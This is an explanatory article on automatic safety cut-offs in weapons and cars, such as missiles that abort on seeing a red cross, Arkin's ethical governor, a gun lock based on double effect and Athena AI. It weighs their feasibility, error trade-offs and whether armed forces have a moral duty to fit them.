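# Automatic safety cut-offs in weapons and vehicles, and the risk that machine override authority grows

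## What is an automatic cut-off, and when does it overrule a person?

An automatic cut-off stops or blocks a weapon or vehicle, without a person's command, when its sensors detect a specified condition. Engineers and ethicists have proposed cut-offs for missiles, guns and cars in the hope of preventing attacks on hospitals, mass shootings and deaths from drunk driving. Each proposal would give a machine limited power to overrule its user.

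Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a building. As the missile approaches, its camera picks up an unexpected red cross, and the missile aborts the strike. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, ask why weapons with advanced seekers (the sensors that guide a missile to its target) could not do this. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal are the three forms of the protective emblem, which marks protected medical staff, vehicles and buildings.

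For the second case, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, imagine a different ending to the shooting at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas. The gunman drives to the store with an assault rifle in his vehicle. When he tries to use the rifle in the car park, or merely to bring it into position, software that has ruled out self-defence locks it. So far they have shown this only in two simulations, which they concede are simple.

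The last example in their paper is a car whose software shuts it down if it perceives that the would-be driver is drunk, with a blood alcohol level above about 0.08 per cent. They cite a figure of more than 10,000 drunk-driving deaths in the United States in 2017. Of the three ideas, this is the closest to existing practice. The Next Web (2021), in its report on the gun proposal, mentioned systems that lock out drivers who fail a breath test.

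### Who stops whom

Much of the diplomatic argument about weapons has been about off switches, which let a person stop the machine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so that the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when. It concludes that users must be able to supervise such a weapon and deactivate it during an attack, in all but the most static and predictable settings. The person then holds override authority, which is the power to make one's decision prevail over another's. An automatic cut-off gives that authority to the machine, which can block an attack even after someone has picked the target or pulled the trigger.

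Saying that the machine overrules the person is shorthand, though. People wrote the rule that a missile applies, perhaps years earlier and far from the fighting, and at the moment of firing their general decision overrides the commander's specific one. Galliott and Scholz similarly doubt that autonomous systems will be capable of moral responsibility in the near term, but hold that such systems can carry out value-laden decisions that people have embedded in design and code.

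How far a cut-off overrules a person also depends on what that person knows. A commander who doesn't know that a building contains a clinic would probably be glad of the abort, whereas the El Paso gunman knew exactly what he meant to do. In *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Zaid Al-Ali argues for guns that block fire at "blatantly illegal" targets, largely because many violations of the law of war come from negligence, fatigue, panic or poor training. A soldier who panics and tries to fire at a shadow, but finds the trigger locked because the shadow is a child, is very unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child on purpose. The argument is plausible, but Al-Ali gives no figure for how many unlawful deaths begin this way.

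Whether the user should be able to reverse a cut-off depends partly on whether it is meant to stop mistakes or settled intentions. A reversible cut-off would hold fire, show the user what the sensors had found, and wait for the user to confirm or cancel. This would catch mistakes but do little to stop a person determined to kill. A final cut-off overrules even a user who has seen what the machine detected and still wants to fire, including one who is right to do so because the machine is wrong.

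### A veto and a power to fire

The override authority in these proposals is mainly a veto, meaning the machine can refuse or stop an action but not start one. Al-Ali stresses this limit. His gun can take away the user's ability to fire without giving that ability to the software. It can stay locked when someone aims at a child, but it cannot shoot the man who is aiming.

The dispute about autonomous weapons does not carry over directly to vetoes, because these weapons can select and attack targets themselves, while a veto only acts on something that a person has already set in motion. Critics argue that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that this criticism rests on a misunderstanding of the legal principle and too broad a definition of the weapons. Whoever is right, an error by a weapon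 that selects its own targets can kill someone whom no person chose to attack.

In practice, the distinction between blocking an action and starting one is less clear. In the El Paso scenario, the software also starts an action by notifying the Texas Rangers, who arrive in time to shoot the gunman if he carries on with a knife. A veto alone can also lead to a death if the locked gun belongs to someone under attack.

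### What fixes the amount of authority

Four features determine how much authority a cut-off has. The trigger is the condition that sets it off, and the action is what it then does. Finality is how far the user can reverse that action. Control of the rule refers to who can later change the trigger or the action.

| Case | Trigger | Action | Finality | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
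| Missile and red cross | An unexpected protective emblem at the target | Aborts the ordered strike | No reversal described once the weapon detects the emblem | The designers, who hard-code a short list |
| Rifle in the car park | An inference that the user is about to kill wrongfully | Locks the gun; software also alerts police | No appeal for the user; the software itself checks for exceptions such as self-defence | The designers; the proposal puts the controls in hardware that nobody can alter |
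| Car and drunk driver | Perceived blood alcohol above a set limit | Shuts the car down | No appeal described; presumably lapses when the driver is sober | Not specified; presumably the maker, or the legislature that sets the limit |

The car has the narrowest condition for cutting off, a single quantity with a numerical threshold. The rifle has by far the widest, because Bringsjord and colleagues require that a guarding AI be able to determine what a person intends and whether the act is forbidden, which amounts to a moral judgement on the user.

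The missile's trigger depends on what people expected to find at the target, as well as on shape and colour. Galliott and Scholz confine the response to protected objects that nobody expected there, because an enemy might paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Planners who already know about the emblem, and have concluded that the enemy is misusing it, therefore keep the decision, which returns much of the authority to people.

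Control of the rule matters most over time, because anyone with the power to issue a software update can widen a trigger that is narrow today. Hardware that nobody can alter would prevent such updates. Bringsjord and colleagues propose it as a defence against hackers, though it would also make a bad rule very hard to fix.

### Whom and what the law of war protects

For weapons of war, the proposals take their triggers from international humanitarian law, the law that governs how armed forces may fight. A protected person or object is someone or something that this law forbids attacking. Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (2005), sets out the main groups, which in plain words are these:

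- Civilians, meaning everyone outside the armed forces, except for such time as they take a direct part in the fighting.
- Civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
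- Medical staff, units and transports that do only medical work, and medical and religious people and objects that properly display the emblem. Medical staff, units and transports lose their protection if they commit acts harmful to the enemy outside their humanitarian function.
- People out of the fight (in legal French, *hors de combat*): captives, people whom wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness have left defenceless, and anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

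The full list also includes relief workers, journalists, peacekeepers, cultural property and people who parachute from an aircraft in distress. The law also imposes a duty that resembles a cut-off. An attacker that learns a target is not a military objective must make every practicable effort to cancel or suspend the attack. An automatic abort would carry out part of what the law already requires of people.

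### What a sensor can recognise

Some of these protections come with a visible sign. *Regulations Concerning Identification* (1977), an annex to a treaty on the victims of international wars, requires an emblem that is as large as appropriate and, wherever possible, displayed on flat surfaces or flags visible from as many directions and as far away as possible. Armed forces may light the emblem at night or make it from materials that instruments can detect. Medical aircraft may carry a blue light that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute. A blue triangle on an orange background marks civil defence workers, and three bright orange circles in a row mark installations such as dams and nuclear power stations.

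These signs are probably the easiest things a camera might have to find on a battlefield, but a painted cross shows only in visible light. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, add that medics and combat troops may drive the same type of armoured vehicle, with only a small emblem to distinguish them.

The amended *Regulations Concerning Identification* (1993) state that the identification rules do not by themselves establish a right to protection, which comes from the treaties. A field hospital that has lost its flag is therefore still protected, but a weapon that checked only for flags would strike it.

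A flag does not guarantee protection either. Under the parent treaty, the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a civilian medical unit can lose its protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, but only after a warning has gone unheeded. A unit does not commit a harmful act by having sentries at the door, light weapons that staff carry to defend themselves and their patients, rifles that staff have taken from the wounded and not yet handed in, or soldiers who are there for treatment. A camera could detect armed men around a red cross, but the image would not show whether they were guards or whether anyone had given a warning.

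Surrender and injury depend more on interpretation. A white flag and raised hands are visible, but the rule protects a person who signals surrender and then abstains from hostile acts, so an observer has to follow what the person does next. A man who lies still may be unconscious or taking cover. The test in the definition published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is whether wounds or sickness have left him "incapable of defending himself". Boulanin and colleagues argue that even if engineers programmed an autonomous weapon to hold fire when it detected a white flag, it would lack a person's ability to adapt to the circumstances, or to show mercy where the law does not require it.

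Civilians and civilian objects carry no general mark. The law defines them by what they are not, and their status can change quickly. A house that enemy troops are using may be a military objective, but it stops being one when they leave. Boulanin and colleagues call such classifications evaluative because they depend on values and on a reading of the particular situation, whereas a weapon's software compares sensor data with stored profiles. Some of the experts they consulted expect better technology to overcome this difficulty in time, while others hold that the law requires human judgement whatever the technology can do. Things that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, are easier to classify.

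A cut-off that responded only to emblems would therefore need little judgement, but it would leave most protected people uncovered. A designer who wanted it to cover every civilian would have to build in nearly all of the judgement that the law now expects of commanders.

### Errors in both directions

A false abort occurs when a cut-off stops a lawful or safe action because the machine misread the situation. For example, a missile might turn away from an ammunition lorry because of the red lettering on its side, a rifle might lock while a woman is defending her home, or a car might strand a sober driver. A missed detection occurs when a cut-off fails to stop an action it is meant to stop, such as a missile strike on a clinic whose red cross is covered in dust.

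After a missed detection, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the device, so the victims are no worse off unless the crew trusted it and relaxed their own checks. A false abort causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. Designers can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, since a more sensitive trigger misses less but aborts wrongly more often. Al-Ali accepts that a gun's software will sometimes misjudge a target because of height, posture, lighting or an obstruction. He argues that the proper test is whether total harm falls, and that societies already apply this test to automated driving. The test is sensible for deciding whether to fit the device, but it doesn't settle who, if anyone, may overrule the machine in a particular case.

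The dispute over cut-offs is about whether a machine should have this power at all, given the lives it might save and the errors it would make, and whether the power would stay narrow. Al-Ali notes the fear, common in the United States, that any limit on the use of firearms will lead to control of the population. He thinks the harm of leaving guns unrestricted far outweighs such worries. But his own plan moves in stages, from research funding to a possible legal mandate for every new civilian and military firearm.

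Bringsjord and colleagues go further when they answer the objection that killers would simply obtain guns without the software. They reply that the guarding AI need not be in the gun. In the *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris, they argue, AI spread across a sensor-rich city could have detected the gunmen on their way and acted to stop them. Their short paper thus expands from a lock on a rifle to a system that monitors a city, but this is only a proposal and does not establish that the scope of working devices expands in the same way.

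## How would a weapon that refuses to strike work?

Published designs for weapons that refuse to strike differ mainly in how much the machine has to determine. A missile might only have to recognize a red cross. A military robot might have to determine whether an attack breaks the laws of war, and a rifle might have to determine whether its holder intends to commit murder. The missile design is a conceptual model, while the robot and rifle designs have run as software, but only in simulation.

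### MinAI: a short list inside the weapon

Galliott and Scholz call their design minimally-just AI, or MinAI. It adds one check to a guided weapon, which would work roughly as follows:

1. People choose the target through the normal military process and supply the target data. The weapon has no part in this choice.
2. As the weapon approaches, its seeker scans the area that the strike would affect.
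3. Software compares what the seeker detects with a short list of protected things: emblems, protected locations, signs of surrender (including beacons) and people who are out of the fight.
4. If something on the list appears that the planners did not expect, the weapon abandons its order and switches to a fail-safe, which is a safer action that its designers fixed in advance.
5. The system keeps a log, so that people can review what happened.

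Galliott and Scholz do not specify the fail-safe, which would be hard to design. A missile cannot stop in mid-air, so it would have to steer towards empty ground or destroy itself at a safe height. If it travels at 250 metres per second and its camera can make out a painted cross from 2 kilometres away, it has eight seconds to detect the emblem, check it against the planners' data and turn away.

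Some entries on the list would be easier to handle than others. Designers could load the coordinates of hospitals, schools and religious sites into the weapon, which would then only need to compare them with its destination, although it would miss a clinic that opened after the coordinates were loaded. Hinck and colleagues point out that radio signals and radar beacons can also mark a medical site, and a weapon with the right receiver could detect these without interpreting an image.

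Planners are supposed to deal with misused emblems before launch, so the weapon reacts only to unexpected ones and needs a record of those the planners expected. For example, planners might find rockets stored under a roof marked with a red cross, take the necessary legal steps and record the emblem as expected. The missile would then ignore that emblem. If an ambulance drove into the yard after launch, its red cross would be unexpected and the missile should abort. The software would therefore have to match each emblem to a place, because a general instruction to ignore red crosses would make the missile ignore the ambulance's as well.

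The rule catches oversights in planning and changes since launch. It does not correct bad decisions made during planning. If a commander wrongly recorded a working hospital as a rocket store, the missile would still strike it. The log is therefore important for investigating such decisions. *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott's conference version of the proposal, has the system record the planners' decision as well, which would at least leave a trail for investigators.

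Designers hard-code the constraints in MinAI, fixing them in advance and leaving the weapon little to interpret. Galliott and Scholz prefer this because they think a more elaborate machine morality would be more likely to introduce fatal errors, especially where interests conflict. In the more cautious conference version, the constraints "may be" hard-coded, and the weapon would only "potentially" recognise people who are out of the fight.

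A designer can hard-code the rule "abort if there is an unexpected red cross", but the weapon still has to recognise the cross. Galliott and Scholz say that the best object-recognition systems are neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting in Geneva, the robotics researcher Darren Ansell describes how image software usually gives a classification with a confidence rating, such as "blue car, 90 per cent". Someone must therefore choose the confidence rating at which a missile aborts, and that choice sets the balance between false aborts and missed detections.

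The short list also leaves out some of the cases that motivate the proposal. Galliott and Scholz mention a guided bomb that struck a railway bridge just as a passenger train was crossing it. The train was unexpected, but it carried no protective emblem and was not a fixed site. A weapon would abort in such a case only if its list included passenger trains, and the list would presumably need buses, ferries and crowds as well. Each addition would save some lives but require the weapon to identify something else.

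Galliott and Scholz accept that adding their MinAI device to an existing weapon would require a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether a new weapon would break international law, and the official commentary extends this to weapons that a state modifies. Galliott and Scholz add that reviewers are used to assessing a weapon's technical performance on the assumption that people decide how to use it, so they would need new methods for a weapon that makes some decisions itself.

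### Arkin's ethical governor

Galliott and Scholz place maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, at the other end of their scale. It would reason about everything that ethics permits or requires, including proportionality, the legal rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They consider the ethical governor the most advanced prototype in this direction. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his team developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology and named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

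Arkin's team designed the governor for robots that find and attack targets themselves. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that carry it out, so in normal operation one part of the machine checks another. MinAI, by contrast, blocks an order from a person.

The governor works from two sets of constraints. Prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and stay in place from one mission to the next, and two people must approve any change to them. Obligations come from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders about when its troops may or must use force, and these change with the mission. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist on both sets, so that an attack must be required by the mission as well as permissible.

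When the robot proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility". Each identification comes with a certainty score, which must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It checks the statements against every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
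3. It checks them against the obligations. At least one must apply, or the robot holds fire and carries on with its mission.
4. It looks for a proportionate way to attack, and blocks the attack if it cannot find one.

The fourth step goes far beyond MinAI. In the prototype, each target had a military necessity score from 1, which justified no collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property), to 5, which justified a high level. The software began with the most effective weapon and estimated the casualties and structural damage from different release positions. If even the least harmful position was too harmful, it repeated the process with a less effective weapon.

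Arkin's team made up the values for this demonstration, but a working version would need real ones. Whoever assigned the score would largely decide how many civilians the machine could kill. Marco Sassòli, an international lawyer who spoke at the ICRC's meeting, argued that a robot might one day estimate the danger to civilians, but that the military advantage of hitting a target changes constantly with the commander's plans and with events on both sides. A score entered before take-off could be wrong by the time the robot used it, so the machine would need constant updates.

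The team tested the governor on a simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a zone where it was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the drone's proposed attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, which the software classed as a cultural landmark. The scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a Taliban gathering at a funeral, so the governor's output matched the human decision.

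In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The rules of engagement required an attack on convoys. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital or the flats, and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. The target's score allowed some collateral damage, so the governor accepted a likely civilian death, a choice a red-cross detector would never have to make.

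These results show that the logic gives the intended answer when it starts from the right facts. The simulation gave the drone those facts, namely that the people at the funeral were enemy fighters and that they were in a cemetery. The team acknowledged that accurate target recognition was a major assumption of its research. At the ICRC meeting five years later, Arkin described the work as a proof of concept that was far from ready for the field. He said that recognizing people who are out of the fight was one of the serious problems still to solve.

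### How an operator can override the governor

The governor sets a single value, permission to fire, to true or false. Arkin and colleagues let an operator reverse it, but they make the change much harder in one direction than in the other.

To override the governor's refusal, two people must send separate coded authorisations, ideally the operator and his or her immediate superior. The screen lists each prohibition that the attack would violate and explains why, and the operator must tick them off one at a time. The system then reports the override to higher authorities and to lawyers, including international ones. From that point Arkin and colleagues regard the robot as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it accept full responsibility. If the governor has permitted an attack, one operator can cancel it immediately, without reading any explanation first.

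The design combines the governor's setting and the operator's override with an exclusive-or, an operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose the governor allows an attack and the operator uses the override to stop it. The governor repeats its checks continually, and a moment later it withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the exclusive-or now gives permission to fire, even though both the governor and the operator have refused. The two-key requirement would presumably prevent this, but a working system would have to handle overrides that stop an attack separately from those that permit one, or cancel the override whenever the governor's setting changed.

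Arkin and colleagues generally advise against using the override to fire and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". They also describe a weaker check for a weapon under a person's direct control. If the operator tries to fire when a constraint forbids it, a warning appears, and the weapon fires only if the operator pulls the trigger again.

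The researchers built part of the software that briefs operators before a mission. It checks the user's identity and training, shows each obligation and any new prohibition in plain language, and asks the user to type their name to accept responsibility. In a feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an inexperienced user, and the program displayed the correct rules. The test showed that the screens worked, but the researchers did not test whether soldiers who read them would break the law less often, which they left to later experiments.

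It is unclear whether the American military ever took up the design. Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". He also told the website Robohub that his group had developed a version of the governor for health care.

### A gun that reasons about its user

The gun lock of Bringsjord and colleagues needs a way to distinguish a murderer from a police officer who shoots to save lives. They use the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about acts that have both good and bad results, which philosophers have long used to justify self-defence and just wars. In their version, an action is acceptable only if it meets all of these conditions:

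- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than some set amount.
- The person intends only the good effects.
- The person does not intend any of the bad effects.
- The bad effects are not the means of achieving the good ones.
- If there are bad effects, the person would prefer a situation in which the action was unnecessary.

The software contains a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from statements in formal logic. In the first simulation, a man is about to shoot innocent people. The program starts from the principle that killing an innocent person is wrong because it ends that person's chance of reaching their future goals, and proves that the shooting is forbidden. It finds no exception under double effect, so it locks the gun. In the second simulation, a police officer kills the gunman to save four other officers. The program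 proves that double effect permits the shot, so the gun must stay unlocked.

On an ordinary Apple laptop, the first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds. Bringsjord and colleagues had done nothing to speed up the program, so a working version might be much faster. The delay still matters because a designer has to decide what the gun does while the program runs. If the gun stays unlocked until the proof is finished, a murderer may be able to fire first, but if it stays locked, the officer has to wait three seconds while a gunman is shooting at her colleagues.

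The simulations assumed that the hardest part of the problem was already solved. The formal definition that the program uses begins with an agent knowing that another person wants a certain goal and intends a certain action that will achieve it. The program received such statements as inputs instead of having to infer them from a camera, a microphone or the movement of a rifle. It was also given a ranking of actions from forbidden to obligatory and a measure of how good or bad each outcome would be. The remaining task was deduction, which computers do well.

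Two of the conditions raise problems. Bringsjord and colleagues say that the last one, about what the person would prefer, is very difficult to express in formal logic, and they leave that for future work. The proof in the second simulation therefore presumably did not cover the full doctrine. The ban on using a bad effect as a means is also a problem for the police case, because they themselves describe officers as saving bystanders "by killing the criminal". Defenders of double effect usually answer that the officer aims to stop the attacker, whose death is a side effect she foresees but does not want. That may be right, but the program's answer would then depend on which description a programmer gave it.

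### A symbol, a rule and an intention

| Design | What the machine must interpret | What people supply in advance | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinAI | Whether the target area contains a listed sign, place or behaviour that nobody expected | The target, the list and the emblems already considered | A conceptual model |
| Ethical governor | Whether an attack breaks a law of war, meets a rule of engagement and is proportionate | The constraints, the certainty thresholds and the value of the target | Simulated drone missions |
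| Gun lock | What the user intends and whether the act is forbidden | An ethical theory and the values of outcomes; in the simulations, the user's intentions too | Two simulations on a laptop |

Suppose two people in a car park are each aiming a rifle at someone, and one is a murderer while the other is a police officer trying to stop him. A MinAI weapon would detect no emblem and would let both fire. The governor could tell them apart if someone had already specified who counted as a lawful target. The gun lock has to distinguish them without that information, even though they look much the same through a camera on the rifle. Uniforms, earlier movements and calls to the police would provide clues, but a plain-clothes officer or a homeowner with a shotgun would still be hard to identify.

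The designs also differ in what evidence could settle a dispute over the machine's decision. If a missile aborts because of a red cross, investigators can check the recorded image for one. If the governor blocks an attack, they can read which constraint it applied, although they may dispute the score for military necessity. If a rifle locks because it classified its owner as a murderer, and the owner claims self-defense, they face the kind of question that a criminal court may spend weeks on.

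### The 2026 proposal for limited-target firearms

In his article for Verfassungsblog, Al-Ali proposes "limited-target firearms", which would lock when the user aimed at certain categories of target. The gun would have to recognise who or what it was aimed at, but not infer why the user wanted to shoot. It therefore needs more sophisticated technology than a red-cross detector, but less than the lock that Bringsjord and colleagues have in mind.

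Al-Ali argues that engineers could use existing targeting technology, which now makes weapons more lethal, to build one that refuses to strike. Precision-guided firearms already combine a digital sight with a ballistic computer and target-tracking software. Military fire-control systems add rangefinders and motion sensors.

The two purposes differ more than Al-Ali suggests. Tracking software helps a user hit a target the user has chosen, and it can do that without identifying the target as a soldier, a nurse or an object. A limited-target firearm would have to make that classification before the user fired. Al-Ali's claims also vary in strength. He first says that it is now possible to program firearms in this way, but later calls such guns conceivable and asks for room to experiment, and he names no prototype.

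Much would depend on which categories of people the weapon recognised. A gun that refused to fire at children could help protect a primary school. However, Al-Ali accepts self-defence as a legitimate use of firearms, so a civilian gun must be able to fire at adults, and an adult victim may look no different from an adult attacker. To protect the victim, the gun would have to assess the situation around it, which brings back much of the problem of judging intention. Soldiers' weapons might be easier to design because they could detect emblems and raised hands, but this would not protect most civilians.

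### What developers have built

Athena AI, from the Australian engineer Stephen Bornstein and his company Cyborg Dynamics, is the closest thing to a working product and descends directly from MinAI. Bradley (2021), in *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets*, traces the concept to a paper by Jason Scholz, who then ran an Australian defence research centre. Bornstein's team and the centre together identified the need for such a product.

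Athena AI identifies people, objects and places on the battlefield and flags for the soldier those that are off limits on legal or humanitarian grounds, such as civilians, hospitals and enemy troops who have surrendered. Bornstein says it can pick out a child, a person with a gun or a person with a red cross, and that a second neural network checks the result of the first. He says its purpose is to help a person pause and look at the situation again. It gives a warning but does not block fire, so override authority stays with the soldier.

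Bornstein told Bradley that the "best ethicists" in the world had helped to develop Athena AI's legal and ethical framework before his team coded any algorithms, and that about five PhDs and ten years of development expertise had supported the project. These are a founder's statements about effort and intentions, and the article gives no figure for how often the software recognises a red cross, misses one or mistakes a fighter for a civilian. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) lists fewer human errors, less harm to civilians and better compliance with the law among the benefits that proponents claim for military AI in general. Athena AI might deliver all three, but trials would be needed to establish this.

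There are signs that such trials have begun. In a product sheet, Athena AI (2023) lists the Australian Army's headquarters, its combat engineers and the weapons division of the government's Defence Science and Technology Group among its key customers. The sheet also mentions independent reviews by that group's human factors specialists and by Deakin University. The customer list shows real interest, but a customer may be paying for a trial, and the mention of a review does not show that its findings were favourable. It is unclear whether any army was using the software in combat by 2026.

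A convincing test would show soldiers realistic scenes containing a known number of protected people, some behind smoke, dust or walls. Researchers would count how many the software found and how many false warnings it gave. They would then compare soldiers with and without the software, because a warning only saves a life if the soldier acts on it.

Turning Athena AI into a cut-off might not take much engineering, since the same recognition software would send its output to the trigger as well as to the screen. But a soldier today can ignore a mistaken warning and fire, whereas with a locked trigger he would have to get the system to release it, find someone with the authority to override it, or use another weapon.

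## Is there a moral duty to let a weapon refuse?

An army isn't obliged to buy a weapon that refuses just because engineers can build one, but Galliott and Scholz think it ought to. In their article, subtitled "The Moral Imperative for Minimally-Just Autonomy", they hold that this imperative stands even if enemies find ways to fool the device.

### The argument, premise by premise

Galliott and Scholz do not set out their argument formally, but it comes to roughly this:

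1. Weapons now hit protected people and places.
2. A simple block inside the weapon could prevent some of these attacks.
3. The block needs no moral agency (the capacity to understand right and wrong and to answer for one's choices), because it only carries out a decision that people have already made.
4. People who can prevent grave wrongs at a modest cost ought to do so.
5. Armed forces therefore ought to develop such blocks and fit them.

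Galliott and Scholz leave the fourth step unstated, but their conclusion depends on it. In the body of the article they say that "we are ethically justified to develop MinAI systems", and a justification is weaker than a duty. Giving blood is justified, for example, but most people would not say that everyone who doesn't give blood does wrong. To establish a duty, Galliott and Scholz have to show that the harm is grave, that the block would work and that it would not be too burdensome.

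Cited examples of the harm include bombs that hit religious sites and a missile that hit a Red Cross facility. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a strike on an elementary school in Minab that killed an estimated 120 children during the 2026 war with Iran. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and the Pentagon announced an investigation.

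Whether a block would have prevented such an attack depends on why it happened. If planners mistook the school for part of the base, a missile carrying the coordinates of local schools could have caught the mistake. If the missile was aimed at the base and went astray, the block would probably have come too late or relied on the same faulty navigation. If planners knew about the school and accepted the risk to it, MinAI would have allowed the strike because the school was expected. The record of attacks on protected places therefore overstates what MinAI could prevent, perhaps by a lot.

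Preventing one attack on a clinic would be enough to make true the claim that a block could prevent "some" attacks. But the fewer attacks the block prevents, the less an army is obliged to give up for it. To keep the cost down, Galliott and Scholz propose that developers share the software and training images with every country. This would help states that could not afford to develop their own, and would put moral pressure on arms companies that ignored it.

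They also say that the technology already exists, which is harder to accept because their design was only a conceptual model. At one point they ask, more cautiously, why "we" should not begin to test such devices. A duty to test is easy to defend because a trial on a firing range costs little and puts no hospital at risk. Whether there is also a duty to fit the device to every missile would depend on the results, especially how often the device was wrong.

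The claim about moral agency looks stronger. In his Verfassungsblog article, Al-Ali points out that regulators require the valve on a hospital oxygen tank to be physically incompatible with the fittings for other gases, so that nobody can connect a patient to carbon dioxide by mistake. The valve carries out the regulators' decision without understanding why it matters, and no one thinks they have handed it a moral choice. A red-cross detector is less certain to work than a valve because it has to interpret an image, but people still make the decision to spare marked hospitals.

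An autonomous weapon also runs code that people wrote, so if human authorship is enough to make delegated restraint acceptable, it might make delegated killing acceptable too. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) oppose such weapons, but they concede in *Programmed to Obey* that if programmers allow a weapon to attack only lawful targets, it is not clear what separates the programmers' decision morally from that of a soldier on the battlefield. Galliott and Scholz, who defend AI in weapons against its critics, may not mind this result. But anyone who wants missiles that spare hospitals and does not want robots that choose whom to kill needs another reason to treat the two differently.

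### Why MaxAI lies beyond duty

Galliott and Scholz call MaxAI supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. The usual example of a supererogatory act is running into a burning house to save a stranger. They think armed forces must develop the short list of blocks, but that developing a machine that reasons about everything ethically permitted or required is optional.

Most of Galliott and Scholz's reasons for preferring MinAI to MaxAI concern reliability. They cite the risk of fatal errors where interests conflict, and note that the neural networks MaxAI would need are hard to question or explain, and perform worse in open settings such as roads and war zones than in controlled ones. The computers might also be too large or expensive for a weapon that an army expects to lose. Galliott and Scholz describe MinAI as a way of limiting the risk while all this remains uncertain.

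They also point out that MaxAI could make a weapon carry out a lethal action that ethics requires, even when its engineers had not foreseen the need for it, whereas MinAI only prevents lethal actions. If MinAI works badly, either a strike that people had already ordered goes ahead or a strike does not happen, and in neither case has the software picked someone to kill.

"Supererogatory" is an odd word for this position, because Galliott and Scholz add that MaxAI might turn out to be unethical, and an act can't be both beyond duty and wrong. They presumably mean that MaxAI would be admirable if it worked and reckless if it did not. In that case, the limits of the duty depend on what engineers can build, and will change as technology improves. If in ten years a missile can recognise a passenger train as reliably as it now might recognise a red cross, the reasoning that made it a duty to block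 attacks on the red cross would also apply to the train, and later perhaps to a judgement about whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive. Galliott and Scholz see part of this problem. They acknowledge the argument that MinAI will become less desirable as MaxAI becomes more robust, but reply that robust MaxAI is a distant prospect. That is a forecast from 2018, and it can't permanently settle what the duty covers.

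### Delegating killing and delegating restraint

Critics of autonomous weapons have several objections that would hold even if the weapons worked perfectly. One is that only a moral agent may decide to kill, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it is taking. As the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) puts it, how people are killed matters as well as whether they are, and a person whom a sensor has matched to a target profile dies without anyone having considered them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, makes a legal version of the argument, saying that human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice and that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

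The objection to machines deciding to kill does not apply to a missile that turns away from a clinic. No machine has decided that anyone should die, and the patients lose no dignity if they are spared without a moral agent considering them, just as a person is not wronged by surviving because a gun jammed.

Whether Asaro's broader claim about justice applies depends on the weapon's design. MinAI detects an unexpected emblem without judging the commander, who may have made an honest mistake. The rifle that Bringsjord and colleagues imagine judges that its user intends murder and, on that basis, takes away his means of self-defence. If justice requires human judgement, an innocent owner could reasonably object that a machine had tried and sentenced him in under a second. So the defence of delegated restraint works well for a weapon that recognises objects, but much less well for one that assesses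 people.

Shany and Shereshevsky base their own objection on the laws of war, which permit a soldier to attack an enemy soldier but never require it. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could legally have shot him but did not, partly because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature". An autonomous weapon would have fired. Across a whole war, Shany and Shereshevsky argue, such weapons could use all the force the law permits against every lawful target, all the time, with no possibility that anyone would decide at the last minute to hold fire.

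A veto does not have this effect, because it leaves the soldier free to show mercy. If his rifle locks when he aims at a medic, he can still decide to spare the man with the trousers. When the device works properly, he loses only the choice to make an attack that the law already forbids. In long-range strikes, a veto might even restore a little of what Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve. Nobody is at the point of impact to see who has just driven into the yard, and an automatic abort would at least give that person a chance of surviving.

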